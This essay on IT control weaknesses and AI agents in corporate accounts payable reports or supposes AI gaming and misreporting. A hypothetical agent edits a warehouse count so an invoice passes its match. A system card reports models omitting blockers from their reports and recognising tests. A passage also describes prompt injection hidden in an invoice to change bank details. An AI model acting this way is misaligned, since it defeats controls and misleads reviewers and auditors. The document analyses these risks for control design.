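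Some of the extra time firms take to repair IT weaknesses is probably spent on testing that other firms skipped. If the bracket buyer had simply removed supplier access from the 40 employees in November and told its auditor that the problem was fixed, an administrator might have had to restore some of that access during the January rush.

Year-end assessments measure repair time only roughly. A weakness that the auditor finds in November and the firm repairs in February looks the same as one that the firm repairs the following October. The studies can distinguish a one-year repair from a three-year one, but they would miss most differences of a few months.

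### What the failure costs

Audit fees are the best-measured cost because US public companies disclose them every year. Weak controls raise these fees because they mean extra work for the auditor and a greater risk of a lawsuit.

Audit fees stay high after the repair. Olbrich cites a 2011 study by Munsif and colleagues that found premiums of 35 percent one year after firms had repaired their weaknesses and 21 percent after two years. A company that would otherwise pay $1 million would pay an extra $350,000 in the first year and $210,000 in the second. That example is about the right size, since the 109 companies with IT weaknesses in the 2007 study paid a median audit fee of about $1.2 million.

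Olbrich's review of earlier research gives two reasons why audit fees may stay high after a firm repairs a control weakness. Auditors set the fee at the start of the audit, when they assess risk by relying heavily on results from earlier years, and they may not reduce their testing in the year of the repair. Olbrich's own analysis found that fees did fall as firms repaired their weaknesses, which is compatible with a premium that shrinks slowly.

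Munsif's percentages cover all types of weakness. *The Cost Stickiness of Information Technology Material Weaknesses* (Navarro, Robb and colleagues, 2020) compared the types using matched groups of firms. The fee premium lasted longer after an IT weakness than after other company-wide weaknesses or weaknesses in a single account. The premium was strongest overall for firms that had repaired weaknesses in data processing. The 35 and 21 percent figures may therefore be too low for IT weaknesses, though any estimate of the difference would be a guess.

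Audit fees are unlikely to be the largest cost. Revlon spent $54 million on its SAP repair, many times what most companies pay for an entire audit. Companies rarely publish such figures and do not have to report separately what they spend on consultants, extra staff and rewritten software, so the average cost of repairing IT weaknesses would be very hard to work out from filings.

In *The Valuation Damage from Financial Systems Weaknesses*, Bruce Weber studied 46 companies that reported between 2005 and 2007 that their controls were ineffective because of their IT systems. He concluded that such weaknesses also clearly reduce shareholder value. Such estimates are hard to interpret when a company releases its control report together with bad results, as Revlon did.

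Hammersley and colleagues, whose research Olbrich and others cite, found that companies that did not fix their control weaknesses paid higher audit fees and interest rates, had poorer credit ratings and were more likely to have their auditor resign.

### Who loses their job

Haislip and colleagues found that chief executives, chief financial officers and directors were more likely to leave after an IT weakness than their counterparts at matched firms without one. The new appointees tended to have more IT expertise, and firms repaired the weakness faster when the new chief financial officer had such expertise.

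Li, Phang and Ho (2019), in *CEO/CFO turnover and subsequent remediation of information technology material weaknesses*, also found more departures, but in their data only a new chief executive helped with the repair. The two results are compatible if a finance chief must understand systems to help, since Li, Phang and Ho looked only at whether the firm had changed its finance chief.

The chief information officer (CIO) is usually the executive most directly responsible for the systems. In *CIO Turnover and Subsequent Remediation of Information Technology Material Weaknesses*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) studied 7,112 firm-years and found that firms with an IT weakness were less likely to replace their CIO, contrary to what they had expected. Firms that did replace the CIO were more likely to repair the weakness. Firms may keep their CIO because nobody else knows the system well enough to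 fix it, but the second finding suggests that this is sometimes a mistake. The researchers could find information on the CIO for only about a tenth of their firms, and the repair test used just 428 firm-years.

Masli, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Senior Executives' IT Management Responsibilities*, found that which executive was held responsible depended on the type of weakness. Chief executives were held responsible for company-wide matters, such as whether the firm's systems fit together, and finance chiefs for whether the financial systems had proper controls. In a smaller test with 216 observations, CIOs were more likely to leave only when the weakness involved systems outside the IT department, such as spreadsheets or outsourced services.

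A study by Rice, Weber and Wu suggests that these job losses give executives a real incentive not to report a weakness. Among firms that restated, those that had reported a weakness beforehand were 15 to 26 percent more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief within a year, 5 to 10 percent more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, and about 6 percent more likely to face SEC enforcement action. The comparison controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and the reaction of the share price. The researchers' explanation is that a manager who has disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later to have known nothing about it.

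### Do IT weaknesses cause the harm?

Firms with IT weaknesses differed from other firms in more than their restatements and forecasts. In the forecast study by Li, Peters and colleagues, they were smaller and far more often unprofitable.

| Group | Firm-years | Reported a loss | Client of a Big Four audit firm | Typical total assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT weakness | 40 | 37.5% | 55% | $530 million |
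| Other material weakness | 277 | 19.5% | 91% | $910 million |
| No material weakness | 2,708 | 8.2% | 93% | $1.6 billion |

Losing money may lead a small company to cut its IT staff, miss its forecasts, restate its accounts and replace its chief executive. An IT weakness would then be a symptom of the financial trouble. This objection applies most strongly to the turnover studies. In the appendices to the paper by Masli and colleagues, chief executive departures had a correlation of 0.13 with the number of IT weaknesses, 0.14 with the number of other weaknesses and −0.20 with profit. Boards seem to have reacted more to poor profits than to control problems, and about as much to other control problems as to IT ones.

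The forecast study did more than most to separate the effect of an IT weakness from other differences between firms. Besides adjusting for those differences, it compared each firm with itself from one year to the next, across 1,444 firm-years, which removes the effect of any permanent differences. Forecast errors grew by 0.031 of the share price at firms that newly reported an IT weakness, relative to firms that had none in either year. They shrank by 0.007 at firms that no longer had one, though that estimate just misses significance at the 5 percent level. The paper also found no significant correlation between a firm's underlying volatility and gaining or losing an IT weakness.

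A year-to-year comparison can't separate the effect of a control weakness from the effect of a bad year. If a large customer goes bankrupt in August, the firm will miss its forecast. Its auditor, now worried, may test the systems more thoroughly and report an access problem that had existed for five years, even though the problem didn't cause the miss. The small improvement after repair may be a better guide to the true effect than the large deterioration at the start, because a firm has to change its systems before it can report that they are fixed, though firms probably also find it easier to finish repairs in a good year. With so few firms in each group, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of either number.

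The strongest reason to think that IT weaknesses cause some of the damage themselves is that the damage depends on the type of weakness. Data processing weaknesses had the closest link with forecast errors, and Navarro and colleagues found the strongest fee premiums for them too. If weaknesses were only signs of a badly run firm, excessive employee access should be as good a sign as faulty data processing. A processing fault changes the numbers directly, whereas excessive access does so only if somebody misuses it or makes a mistake. Companies report access problems most often, so the average IT weakness is probably less harmful than these studies' most striking results suggest.

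## How AI agents enter core business processes, and what has happened so far

To handle supplier invoices, an AI agent needs to process data and have access rights. It could therefore cause both the most common kind of IT weakness and the kind that seems to do the most damage.

Agents can enter a core process without anyone announcing a new system. A firm may build one and connect it to its ERP system. An ERP vendor may add one in a routine update, and an administrator then switches the agent on. An accounts payable team may try one and keep using it for real work. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy's guide, lists these routes and recommends finding the agents already running before designing any controls.

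KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that when agents are built into a vendor's software, the usual report from the vendor's auditors, known as a SOC 1 report, may not address all the risks. It also warns that a firm using the software may be unable to see or control how the vendor governs the underlying model.

### The bracket invoice, handled by an agent

Suppose the manufacturer that buys steel brackets gives an agent all of its payables clerk's work and some of its buyer's work. The agent reads invoices, tries to clear those the ERP system blocks, and proposes payments. As before, the firm ordered 1,000 brackets at $12 each, the warehouse counted 980, and the supplier billed for the full $12,000.

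The agent starts by reading the supplier's PDF and entering the invoice number, quantity, price and total in the ERP system. If it misreads $12,000 as $17,000, the three-way match blocks the invoice because the total no longer agrees with the order and the delivery record. The match still catches most serious reading errors on invoices for goods, but it can't check a bill for machine repairs that has no order or delivery record. The main automated protection against paying that bill twice is the duplicate check, which compares invoice numbers and other details. If the supplier sends the bill by email and again by post, and the agent reads the invoice number differently each time, the check may miss the duplicate.

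A fraudster could also hide instructions to the agent in an invoice, such as a line in tiny white type telling it to replace the supplier's bank account number before paying. This is called prompt injection, and no supplier fraud aimed at a human clerk works quite like it. The safest defense works even if the agent tries to follow the instruction. Uniqus Consultech recommends giving the agent that processes invoices no right to change supplier records, and holding any change of bank details until someone has verified it independently. The bracket buyer already has a second employee confirm bank details with the supplier, and that control still works as long as the agent can't enter the confirmation.

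Many firms may not be ready for this kind of fraud. In a survey of more than 370 specialists at North American companies, fewer than 40 percent of audit leaders believed that their company had the right processes to detect AI-enabled fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Internal Auditors Say Companies Not Ready for AI-Enabled Fraud*, 2026). The question covers much more than doctored invoices, and the answers measure confidence, not how much fraud got through.

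The next step is the match. If the ERP system's fixed match still handles it, the system blocks the invoice every time, as before. KPMG describes an alternative in which the agent performs the match itself, using documents in several formats and following business rules given to it as instructions. That could save a lot of work when suppliers send unusual paperwork. But the control then depends on how the agent applies the rule, and the agent might pass the invoice because the supplier's email describes the difference as rounding. Uniqus Consultech recommends leaving the match and the tolerance check to a fixed routine that the agent can't alter.

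The blocked invoice then goes to the agent instead of the buyer. The agent finds a photo of the carrier's delivery note, which lists 1,000 brackets, and treats the warehouse count as a mistake. It changes the delivery record from 980 to 1,000. The match now passes, and the firm is about to pay $240 for 20 brackets it never received.

The match ran as configured, but the agent had changed the warehouse's record to make it agree. The firm counts deliveries to check the supplier's claim on the delivery note, so changing the count to match the note removes that check, even though the clerk may have miscounted. Before the firm used the agent, the buyer who wanted the invoice cleared could not edit the warehouse's record. KPMG warns that agents can combine separate roles in one process in this way, and that they may exploit loopholes to finish a task.

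The errors could add up without being noticed. If the agent did this for a quarter of the firm's $200 million of raw materials, with a 2 percent shortfall each time, the firm would overpay by $1 million a year, or about $83,000 a month. That is too little to trigger the controller's investigation, even at the stricter threshold of $250,000 a month, and below the $5 million that would make an error material.

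An agent can safely make some corrections on its own. If the invoice lists 50 boxes and the delivery record lists 1,000 brackets, the agent could convert the units without anyone checking the goods. The firm could let it change unit codes but only propose changes to quantities, which a warehouse clerk would approve after a recount. This restores the separation of duties and adds a few minutes to the process.

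Finally, the agent adds the invoice to the week's payment list with a note that the delivery documents support 1,000 brackets. The duplicate check runs as before. A treasury employee still has to release the money, but her review can't catch this error because every record she can see agrees. For other errors, the value of her review depends on whether she checks more than the agent's note. Uniqus Consultech advises that, for significant judgments, reviewers write down what they expect before they read the agent's explanation.

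An auditor would find more records of this purchase than of many that people handle, but the ordinary system log leaves gaps.

| Step | What the ERP system's log shows | What an auditor would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent's account entered the invoice | The original PDF, and the model version and instructions in use that day |
| Matching | The system blocked the invoice | Nothing more for the fixed match; the agent's inputs and rules if it did the matching |
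| Correcting | The agent's account changed 980 to 1,000 | The delivery note it used, and evidence that a person recounted |
| Proposing payment | The agent's account listed the invoice; a treasury employee released it | What she looked at before releasing it |

KPMG points out that the trail is even weaker if agents use a shared service account, because the log then can't show which agent made the change. The agent's own explanation is also poor evidence that a check took place. In an example from Uniqus Consultech, an agent prepares a reconciliation and also drafts the review memo, so it produces evidence about its own work.

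### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Three accounting professors, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote the guidance. It keeps the five components and seventeen principles of COSO's 2013 framework and explains what each requires when software can give different answers to the same question. It starts from the premise that a firm should treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs checking.

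COSO sorts uses of AI into eight types based on what the system does, not on the product, because products change quickly. The bracket buyer's agent falls under at least three: extracting data from documents, processing and reconciling transactions, and "workflow orchestration", COSO's term for agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. For each type, COSO lists typical risks and suggested controls.

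The guidance also sets out six steps for putting controls in place. For invoices, they would look roughly like this:

1. Govern. The firm sets up a committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk and the business units, which approves the most consequential uses, and names an owner for each one.
2. Inventory. It lists every use of AI, including uses that nobody approved, known as shadow AI. COSO's sample entry for reading invoices records the owner, the purpose, the data source, the model, where it runs and how critical it is.
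3. Assess. It works out what could go wrong, such as a supplier changing its invoice layout or the vendor updating the model.
4. Design. It chooses controls for each significant risk. For invoices, COSO suggests human review of new layouts and monthly checks of accuracy.
5. Implement. It builds the controls into daily work and trains the people who use and review the system.
6. Monitor. It tracks results against limits set in advance and tests the system again after a vendor's update. Then it returns to the first step.

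The inventory of agents is probably the most useful step, because a firm can't control an agent it doesn't know about. It also easily goes out of date. COSO's sample entry names GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and such an entry becomes wrong as soon as the vendor replaces the model. Uniqus Consultech suggests one row for each capability in each workflow, and would treat any agent missing from the list as a control gap.

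For uses with significant impact, COSO wants records detailed enough to support an investigation or audit. These can include the prompts (the instructions given to the model), the outputs, and the model's version and settings. Deloitte's list also includes key inputs and approvals. Suppose the vendor updates the bracket buyer's model on June 10, and in August a warehouse manager notices that the agent has been overriding counts she knows were right. If the log records model versions, the firm can recheck only the corrections made since June 10 instead of the whole year's.

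Prompts need the same care as program code. Adding "resolve small differences without escalating" to the agent's instructions could have the same effect as raising the match tolerance. Uniqus Consultech calls an untracked edit like this "an unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English". A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. To detect that, the consultancy proposes regularly running a fixed set of test cases and comparing the results with earlier ones, though it acknowledges that a difference in results does not prove when the change happened or what caused it.

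In one of COSO's examples, an agent that reconciles accounts may post entries by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a limit that the firm has validated. Everything else goes to a person, and several people must approve any change to the limit. The limit works only if high confidence means few errors, so the firm has to check a sample of the entries the agent posts.

A small sample won't reliably catch an agent's errors. Suppose the agent posts 9,000 invoices a month without human review and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong, which is 45 invoices. A sample of 60 would contain no errors about 74 percent of the time (0.995^60 ≈ 0.74), so a firm that checked 60 and found none would have learned very little. To have a 95 percent chance of finding even one, it would have to check about 600. That is still less than 7 percent of the invoices, so the agent could save plenty of work.

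Deloitte regards the guidance as an addition to the 2013 framework, not a prescriptive rulebook, and neither the SEC nor the PCAOB issued it. It is too new to know whether firms that follow it make fewer errors. Its main value for now is that management and auditors can work from the same list of questions.

### When an agent falls within ICFR

Firms don't need financial controls over every AI tool. An assistant that answers employees' questions about the travel policy can be wrong without affecting the accounts. Uniqus Consultech would bring an agent within internal control over financial reporting if it does any of the following:

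- performs or supports a control, or produces information that a control relies on
- initiates, authorizes or records a transaction
- changes master data, such as supplier records and prices
- can affect a significant account or disclosure in some other way

The bracket buyer's agent meets most of these tests. The last one also covers agents outside the finance department, such as one that schedules deliveries, since its choices could affect the quarter a purchase falls in.

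COSO asks more narrowly whether management relies on the AI system as evidence that a control works. If the system matches entries to documents and a manager approves them after looking only at its output, management is relying on the system, and the firm should keep the prompt, settings, model version and a record of how it resolved exceptions. If the system only suggests matches and an employee redoes the matching, management is not relying on it, and the firm may need less evidence.

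COSO treats the firm as not relying on the agent even when the employee redoes only a sample of its work, which seems generous. If she redoes 60 matches out of 9,000, the firm still depends on the agent for the other 8,940, and as the calculation above suggests, her sample may be weak evidence about them. An auditor might reasonably ask for the fuller evidence in that case.

Using an agent within ICFR also makes year-end harder to manage. Uniqus Consultech argues that if a model's behavior is integral to a key control, updating the model creates a new control, which has to run long enough for management to rely on it. If the provider retires the old version in mid-November, a firm with a December year-end has about six weeks to test the replacement, put it into use and collect evidence.

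### How many firms use agents in finance

Figures on the use of agents in finance departments are weak. Deloitte reports that 25 percent of organizations have a fully implemented AI governance program and 21 percent have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. These figures measure governance rather than use, since an organization without a governance model may have agents running unsupervised or no agents at all.

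The figures also don't separate pilots from live use, which matters because an agent in a pilot may not change the accounts. Uniqus Consultech recommends that firms first run an agent "in shadow", where it processes real invoices alongside the staff and the firm compares the results, but nothing the agent does reaches the ledger. Managers could truthfully tell a survey that their firm uses AI agents in accounts payable whether their agent is at this stage or posts 9,000 invoices a month. A more useful survey would ask whether the agent can change a financial record without a person approving it, and what share of transactions it handles that way.

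Consultants say companies already use AI agents in finance. Uniqus Consultech wrote in September 2026 that agents now read invoices, prepare accruals, match customers' payments to bills and initiate actions, but it did not say how many firms use them. Firms that advise on agents are likely to meet the companies that use them most, so they probably overestimate how common live use is.

### A company that doubled its output

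Software development has far better data because its systems already log who wrote each change and who approved it. AI is also widely used there, with more than 70 percent of developers reporting daily use in 2026. That figure comes from the background to a study of one company's rollout, which is the closest thing to an archival study of AI agents in a business process.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

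The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests each a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, nearly 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. Neither the share of changes that developers later reverted nor the share needing fixes after the merge rose.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 46 percent to AI use. Two methods that compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started gave about 14 and 18 percent, and neither estimate was significant at the 5 percent level.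 They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, which is plausible, but the range is wide.

Reviewers' workload changed far more than the error measures did. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
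| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment that a person wrote | 39% | 21% |
| An approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review rose even more than their share did. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. People kept reviewing, and the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by roughly two thirds, but they could not keep up with the volume.

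The flat revert rate is only partly reassuring. Developers revert a change when they notice that it causes a problem, and they notice fewer subtle problems when fewer people read the code. Some faults also take longer to surface than the ten months between the mandate and the end of the study. He et al. call reverts and merges coarse measures of quality. Still, the study shows that AI-authored work caused no visible wave of breakdowns, even at a company where it came to make up most of the code.

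Results from one company can't establish what is typical, and conditions at this one were unusually favorable. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and its developers gained much more in newer code than in code from before 2022, where the estimated gain was 12 percent and not statistically significant. Accounting often runs on old, heavily customized systems, so the gains there may be smaller too.

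There is some evidence that AI-written code gets less review elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organizations, where about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active contributors account for most of it. The effect is in the same direction as at the company that He and colleagues studied, but much smaller.

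At a firm that writes some of its own financial software, code review is part of the IT general controls over program changes, and a silent approval leaves an auditor little evidence that anyone examined the change. The treasury employee at the bracket buyer is in much the same position as the reviewers. If the agent doubles the invoices on her weekly list and she has no more time, she will probably approve more of them without looking.

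### When an agent leaves out what went wrong

A reviewer with little time has to rely on the agent's report of its own work. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

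OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the release, covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". An omission would mislead a reviewer whatever its cause, though the section's name may suggest intent.

Suppose the bracket buyer's agent can't open the photo of the delivery note. It proposes the payment anyway, and its note mentions the order, the invoice and the delivery record but not the photo. Every statement in the note is true, so a person who checked it against the records would find no error, and the treasury employee has no reason to suspect that the agent skipped a document.

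OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The bracket buyer could likewise instruct its agent to list every file it failed to open, but that control would work only when the agent followed the instruction. It would be safer to have the software that opens files record each failure and hold the invoice, without relying on the agent's report.

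The tests compare new models with an older one on tasks that OpenAI designed, so they don't show how often an agent in accounts payable would omit a problem. The true rate could also be higher than such tests suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's observation that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and often criticizes OpenAI, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

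### Failures on record

The many failures described in the professional guidance are illustrations. In COSO's case of the "vanishing accrual", an accounting team used AI to estimate expenses that suppliers had not yet billed, based on past invoices. One supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and the system stopped recording the expense in months without a bill. If the supplier charged $90,000 a quarter, recorded costs would be $30,000 too low in the first month. The team found the gap when it compared actual and expected figures at month-end. The error delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month.

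In another of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting caused an AI system to flag good matches as exceptions, which delayed the close by two days. COSO names no company in any of these cases, and KPMG's guidance doesn't either. The examples show how an error could arise and which check might catch it, such as the ordinary monthly review that caught the missing accrual, but not how often agents fail or how much the failures cost. Real cases may be hard to find because a firm that catches an agent's mistake before closing its books has little reason to publicize it.

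No company appears to have blamed a material weakness or a restatement on an AI agent in its filings, but nobody seems to have searched the filings systematically, so a few cases may exist. Companies do mention AI in their risk factors, the part of an annual report that warns investors what could go wrong. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) listed generative AI among the themes it had seen there that year. It also advised companies to disclose when a material risk had already occurred, so a company that had suffered a material loss from an agent should not present it as only a possibility.

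The lack of reported failures could mean that agents in finance are working well, or that few firms let them change the accounts without approval. If 2,000 public companies had agents posting to their ledgers for a full year, the absence of any reported weakness would be strong evidence that serious failures were rare. With only 20 companies, it would be almost no evidence. Without figures on live use, nobody can tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

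The closest link between AI and reported weaknesses is indirect. In its study of 2025 annual reports, KPMG notes that the ERP upgrades straining some accounting teams are meant to support AI adoption. If so, AI may already be contributing to control problems before any agent processes an invoice, because firms are changing their core systems to prepare for it.

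## Which ERP lessons carry over to AI agents, and where the analogy breaks

AI agents have almost no public record of control failures yet, so a firm that wants to know what might go wrong has to reason from something similar. ERP systems are the obvious comparison. The argument that their problems will recur has four premises:

1. Agents, like ERP systems, move controls into software.
2. Firms put agents to work before they have redesigned the controls around them.
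3. In ERP projects, that gap produced weaknesses that firms were slow to repair.
4. Agents resemble ERP systems in the respects that produced those weaknesses.

If all four premises hold, firms should expect rushed adoption, documentation lag and slow remediation again. The premise that agents resemble ERP systems is the most doubtful, because they differ in at least seven ways that matter for controls. Some of those differences make these problems less likely.

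### Do agents move controls into software?

When the manufacturer that buys steel brackets installed its ERP system, a rule, the three-way match, replaced a supervisor who compared invoices with delivery notes. An agent that handles the invoices the match has blocked takes over work the firm had left to the buyer because nobody could write a rule for it. One could therefore object that agents take over work and leave the controls where they were, in the ERP system.

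The experiment in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) fits this objection. Its agent runs business processes from start to finish on a live ERP system by writing and executing its own code. The system enforces some validation rules, but the agent has to work out most of the business logic itself. At the bracket buyer, the software might reject an order that names no supplier but accept one that names the wrong supplier.

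The buyer also acted as a control. When she phoned the warehouse about the 20 missing brackets, she was checking the supplier's claim as well as clearing a backlog. Firms rarely write such checks down, so they may not notice when they lose them. The agent that replaces her depends on the same IT general controls as the match, because someone has to decide what it can access and who can change its instructions, and check that last night's delivery records arrived.

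The premise therefore holds for an agent that acts without a person's approval, but hardly applies to one that only drafts. An agent that writes its own code adds a risk that an ordinary user doesn't, because code that writes straight to the database will skip any checks that exist only on the data-entry screen.

### Do firms deploy agents before the controls are ready?

The best objection to the premise that firms have rushed to adopt AI agents is that most finance departments haven't deployed much yet. In KPMG's *Revolutionizing internal controls* (2026), 55 percent of finance and accounting functions were running pilots or just starting with AI and similar technology, 15 percent had not started, and only 5 percent reported a high level of progress.

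Firms adopting agents also have more warning than the ERP firms in Morris's study, which started using their systems before Section 404 reports existed. A public company that gives an agent access to its ledger knows that management must assess its controls at year-end, and COSO published its guidance on generative AI before most finance departments had got very far with adoption.

A pilot that processes real invoices and changes real records is already live use. The people who check controls also tend to learn about agents later than the people who use them. Charles King, a partner at KPMG, says it is harder for risk managers and internal auditors to plan their own use of agents when the accounting department has none. He was talking about auditors' use of AI, but the same probably applies to their ability to test it.

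The decision to use an agent may also never reach the people who answer for the accounts. In *When AI Writes the Number*, Sampath (2026) argues, without data, against treating AI governance as the IT department's job. Under that approach, an officer who certifies the accounts could find that nobody in the firm can account for a number a model produced.

An ERP project requires some preparation, since a firm can't replace its ledger without a budget, a test phase and a go-live date. An administrator can switch on a vendor's AI agent without any of these. Firms that give agents real authority may plausibly be doing so before their controls are ready, but nobody has measured how many prepared them beforehand.

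### Did haste in ERP projects lead to slow repairs?

No study has followed a group of firms from a hurried ERP go-live through a reported control weakness to its repair. Research on established ERP systems mostly finds fewer weaknesses. The finding that IT weaknesses last longer comes from firms that reported one for any reason, many of which may not have changed systems.

Revlon is the best reply because we can trace the whole chain there, from a launch with too few trained people to a material weakness and an expensive repair. The case for these mechanisms also doesn't depend on statistics. A firm that drops a manual check and leaves its invoice matching set to warn rather than block will pay some invoices it should have stopped.

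The ERP record doesn't show how often changeovers lead to reported control weaknesses, but even a generous guess gives a fairly low rate. KPMG found material weaknesses in 238 of 3,307 annual reports, or about 7 percent. If, for illustration, a recent changeover raised this to 12 percent, five more firms than usual would report a weakness for every 100 that changed systems. If 36 percent of those five reported one again in a later year, as KPMG's companies did, the changeovers would account for about two repeat cases per 100 firms. So even if agents followed the ERP pattern exactly, most firms would never report a problem.

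This premise is therefore better as an account of how controls break than as a forecast of how often.

### The assumptions behind financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act more than twenty years before firms could use AI agents, and some of the assumptions behind its rules may not hold for agents. In a 2026 paper, Alex Li listed what Sections 302 and 404 assume about controls and compared each assumption with how agents behave, a method called assumption-violation mapping. The rules assume that humans design, operate and monitor controls, that someone can identify who operated each one, and that an auditor can reconstruct the evidence afterwards.

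Li identifies six structural gaps that open when agents take part in financial reporting, and describes three ways a material weakness could result. Li also relates agents' behavior to the five components of the COSO framework and proposes agent-specific additions to it. The chief executive has to certify that the company's controls give reasonable assurance. Li's main conclusion is that this certification is worth less if a material part of the accounts depends on decisions that nobody can inspect or reconstruct.

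One objection is that chief executives never understood ERP software either. The head of the bracket company has not read the code behind the three-way match and relies on people who tested it. The rules also don't require controls to work identically every time. The PCAOB describes internal control as a process that "involves human diligence and compliance" and can fail through lapses in judgment. A tired supervisor's review of invoices is no more reproducible than an agent's.

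Li seems to have moved toward this view. In an earlier version of the paper, Li wrote that the law assumes control activities are "deterministic, observable, and reproducible", and argued that a chief executive "cannot meaningfully evaluate" what an autonomous agent does. The later version drops the assumption about determinism, leaves out the lowest tier of agents and concludes only that the certification may lose value when nobody can reconstruct the decisions behind the numbers. That claim is easier to defend, and firms can address the problem by keeping better records. The paper is conceptual, so it provides no evidence of how often any of this happens.

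Uniqus Consultech has its own list of four assumptions that agents challenge, which overlaps with Li's. An ERP system leaves most of them intact.

| Control designs assume that | In an ERP system | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable person makes each judgment | Mostly true, since the software applies rules and staff decide the rest | The agent may propose an entry and also write the reason for it |
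| Job roles keep duties separate | True if the access rights are right | One agent may initiate, authorize, record and pay unless the firm prevents it |
| Software does the same thing every time | True of the built-in checks | Often false |
| Changes arrive in planned releases | Mostly true, though cloud updates come more often | The model, instructions and data can each change separately |

Uniqus Consultech calls agentic finance "not a new control problem", arguing that familiar issues now arise in faster workflows with fewer people. That seems right about the questions an auditor has to ask. But the usual ways of answering them, such as reviewing user roles and testing an automated check once, suit software that follows fixed rules.

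### More discretion and less repetition

An ERP system narrows what employees can do, which Heese and Pacelli proposed as one reason violations fell after adoption. An AI agent brings discretion back into routine transactions.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, gives some idea of the errors to expect. Of the attempts that ended with wrong figures, 44 percent went wrong because the agent misread instructions. In one case, an agent paid a full month's salary twice a month. Another 28 percent went wrong through poor professional judgment, where the agent ignored a practice that an expert would follow by default.

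The strongest agents made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were misreadings and poor judgment, which are harder to catch. These explained 85 percent of the failed attempts by the twelve Claude and GPT agents, while faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet explained only 13 percent. For eight agents from other developers, the shares were 52 and 47 percent. A misread instruction produces a tidy spreadsheet with the wrong answer, while a broken formula often produces a visible error or a total that doesn't agree.

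Suppose the bracket buyer's contract gives a 3 percent discount on every bracket after the first 50,000 in a year. An agent checking invoices against the contract misreads this as a discount on single orders of more than 50,000. The firm buys 60,000 brackets in small orders, and the supplier never applies the discount. The firm overpays by $3,600, but the records all match. A price table with the discount built in would have caught the error, as long as someone had read the contract correctly once to set it up.

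Accounting as a whole is still hard for agents. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and accruing expenses, in simulated workplaces with an accounting system and files. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4 percent against grading criteria written by accounting experts. Stronger models have come out since that result in July. The score also doesn't show what share of invoices an agent would get wrong, since most invoices are easier than tasks experts write to test the best models.

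One study found that, within a fixed budget, models scored lower on tasks where they used more computation. If the same is true of invoices, a firm could add an inexpensive control by sending the ones its agent worked on longest to a person.

Discretion can also reduce errors. When a warehouse clerk types deliveries into a spreadsheet because the new screen is too slow, an agent could enter them in the ERP system the same evening. A firm that uses agents this way may end up with fewer uncontrolled records than before.

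Agents are also less consistent than ERP systems. An agent might block a 2 percent overcharge on Monday and let the same overcharge through on Friday. If the ERP system's match blocks it on Monday, it will block it on Friday too unless someone has changed the match, so one good test of the match is enough.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency. An agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because the measure is designed to exclude accuracy.

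A study of 15 models on two benchmarks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Its measure of reliability also includes how well an agent copes with small changes, such as a new date format, and whether the agent's confidence matches its results. The work dates from early 2026 and neither benchmark was built around a firm's accounts, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best models would handle invoices.

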